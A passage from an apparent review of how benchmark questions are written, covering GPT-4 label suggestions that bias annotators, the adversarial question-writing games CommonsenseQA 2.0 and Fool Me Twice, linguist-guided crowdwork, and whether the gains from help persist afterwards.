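In WANLI's pilots, letting people revise freely often brought back familiar artefacts, so more freedom would not necessarily have made the dataset more varied. Workers paid by the item have reason to fall back on a formula, unlike the story writers, who were trying to be as creative as possible.

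### Suggested answers

A model's suggestions can influence an item's answer key as well as its wording. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators marked themes, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated, in excerpts from recorded conversations. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked without seeing them, and between 81% and 87% when they could see them, depending on how the page displayed the suggestions.

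Annotators were more confident with GPT-4's suggestions, but no faster. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although the assisted version also asked them to rate the suggestions. They applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to four of the 200 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. Its F1, calculated here from labels instead of words, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, so the score rose because the assisted labels were closer to those answers.

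A test whose answers came from a model's suggestions could make that model look better than it is in the same way. The risk should be smaller in extractive question answering, where the passage usually determines the answer. It is greater in natural language inference, where WANLI's workers disagreed on about a quarter of the items they had not revised. Collecting labels from people who haven't seen the model's answer, as Wallace and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

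### How far this applies to test items

The story and essay experiments are only a rough guide to writing test questions, because questions are much shorter and need one right answer, and their writers often earn a bonus for fooling a model.

Suggestions probably have more influence on shorter texts. A story writer can keep a suggested opening and change everything that follows, but someone who accepts a suggested ten-word question has accepted the whole item. The product pitches were shorter than the stories, and their wording stayed more alike even after people edited them, but that may be partly because every pitch had to describe the same camera.

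Questions vary partly because the passages do. Two people with the same habits will write different questions if one is given a passage about a volcano and the other a passage about a rugby match. An embedding model might therefore rate a collection of questions as varied even if half of them begin with "how many". A fairer test would have many people write about the same few passages and compare the kinds of questions they ask.

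A test question needs one right answer, so checkers reject a strange question if they can't agree on its answer, even though readers may enjoy an equally strange story. This requirement also makes "appropriate" easier to measure in a test question than in a story. Novelty is different from difficulty. Readers rated stories written entirely by GPT-4 Turbo as more creative than human ones, but Gill and colleagues found that test questions from a version of the same model were usually easier for models.

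Jo and Raghavan's originality bonus rewarded writers for differing from one another. A bonus for fooling a model is similar, but if the model is fixed, a writer can submit the same trick as everyone else and still collect the bonus each time it works. Retraining the model brings the two incentives closer together, because a popular trick soon stops working.

When every writer uses the same generator, their questions are likely to become more alike in form, even if each person produces some they would not have thought of alone. Two plausible remedies are to give writers different suggestions and to pay extra for unusual questions. Both worked at least partly in experiments on other kinds of writing, but those experiments did not include exam or benchmark questions.

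### Games

Some projects try to draw out better ideas without a generator. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers played a game in which they wrote yes/no questions or statements to fool a model. The game showed each player a topic and a phrase. Given "playing card" and "is capable of", one player wrote, "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese."

A question that fooled the model earned five points, plus four for using the topic prompt and four for using the phrase prompt, so using both prompts could earn more points than fooling the model. Players lost points if the checkers rejected a question or disagreed with its answer. Talmor and colleagues write that the prompts spark players' creativity. The prompts certainly spread the questions over many subjects, as the final set covers 1,868 topics and the most common appears in only 0.2% of questions.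 But the researchers had chosen those topics, so this variety is little evidence of the players' inventiveness.

In an average 18-minute session of the game, a player wrote 32 questions and checked 26, spending less than 20 seconds on each. Only 14,343 of the 144,682 questions made it into the dataset. These cost $0.17 apiece, about half as much as those in the first version. More than 85% of them were written by 55 people, so the dataset may reflect individual writers' habits, a problem that Geva and colleagues described.

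Small changes to the game affected the questions:

- When the game began to show players a chart of their results, the share of questions that beat the model rose from 26.8% in the previous ten days to 35% in the next ten.
- When it began to notify players of bad questions and take away points for them, checkers agreed with the players' answers more often, by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions became easier, and the accuracy of one strong model rose from 66% to almost 70%.
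- As the researchers retrained the opponent, the accuracy of the strongest models they tested fell from 74% to 66%. These models were much larger than the opponent, so players had not merely found its private weaknesses.

None of these changes was measured against a comparison group, so practice or a change in who was playing may explain part of them. The second result shows a trade-off between the two parts of creativity. Players who feared a penalty wrote questions that were more often appropriate, but they took fewer risks.

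*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes another game, in which the opponent is a person. Google employees wrote true or false claims about Wikipedia pages, and another player then saw two claims and had to spot the false one. They started with up to 120 points and lost some with every second and every hint. If a player started with 120 points and answered correctly with 70 left, they kept the 70 and the author got the other 50.

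If the player chose wrongly, neither the player nor the author got any points. The author therefore did best with a claim that was difficult but possible to judge, whereas a bonus for model errors can also reward an impossible question. Authors also earned extra points when players liked their claims, which gave them a direct reason to write interesting ones.

The claims were harder to judge from their wording alone than those in FEVER, the older fact-checking dataset. A model given only the claim classified 61.9% of them correctly, compared with 79.1% in FEVER. The game may not be the only reason for the difference, since crowdworkers wrote the FEVER claims and employees of a technology company wrote these claims.

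Eisenschlos and colleagues also examined 50 claims that had fooled both people and models. About a quarter depended on the order or timing of events, and another quarter on some other kind of reasoning. Others paraphrased the source heavily, pointed readers to the wrong part of the page or used a point on which sources disagreed. One true claim was that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin. The page said only that he had married his cousin and they had a son.

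This is better evidence of invention than an error rate, because it shows what the writers did. But the researchers had selected the hardest claims, so it doesn't show how common such ideas were. Sung and colleagues also found that the claims, which make up the FM2 dataset, did not stay especially hard for models.

### A linguist's feedback

An expert can also push writers away from their habits. Parrish and colleagues divided their crowdworkers into three groups. One received no expert guidance, one received the linguists' lists of banned words and paid challenges, and the third could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. The challenges included writing a hypothesis that shared no main words with the premise and writing one that reversed the order in which the premise mentioned two people or things.

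A model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the first group's items, 82% on the second's and 84% on the third's. Checkers accepted about 90% and 91% of the items from the guided groups, compared with 94% from the unguided group.

In the last three rounds, the linguists also posted creative examples in the chatroom for inspiration. Neither the examples nor the conversations had any measurable effect on the finished items, which suggests that inspiration alone may not help. The specific rules and bonuses, however, were associated with harder items.

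Parrish and colleagues estimated that each item cost about $0.38 without expert guidance, $0.50 with it, and $0.60 with both guidance and the chatroom. Most of the difference was the linguists' time, at an assumed $40 an hour. Workers attempted the optional challenges on only 21% to 29% of items, and more than half of those in the guided groups said they would have done more for better pay. About 86% of the guided workers found the work more enjoyable than typical tasks on the marketplace, compared with 68% of the unguided group.

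Some of the originality came from outside the writer, as it does with a generator. A linguist who asks for two names in reverse order has supplied part of the idea, though the writer still has to find a sentence in which that order works.

### After the help stops

If a model or an expert makes people more inventive, some of the improvement should remain when they write alone. That may not always happen. Jo and Raghavan cite earlier studies in which AI help made people's work more novel at first but may have weakened their own creative performance once the help was gone. In the essay experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who had worked with one assistant were the least confident about writing well on their own, though confidence is a weak guide to ability.

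In a separate experiment on mathematics, Kumar and colleagues tested people after the help had ended. Participants worked on two problems, some with a model as a tutor, and then tried similar problems alone. On the later problems, they got about 42% right if they had received no help, 59% after working with the tutor, and 65% after working with the tutor and two simulated classmates who made mistakes. The tutor was instructed to give hints instead of solutions, so a tool that supplies finished answers might not have the same effect.

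The same design would work for test questions. Everyone would first write questions alone about a few passages. Half the writers, chosen at random, would then use a generator or write against a live model for several sessions while the others kept writing unaided. Finally, everyone would write alone again about new passages. Graders who didn't know who had received help would rate the questions for originality and validity, and several models not used in the writing would answer them. If the assisted group wrote faster in the middle sessions but its final questions were no more original than the other group's, the model would have made the writers faster but not more creative.
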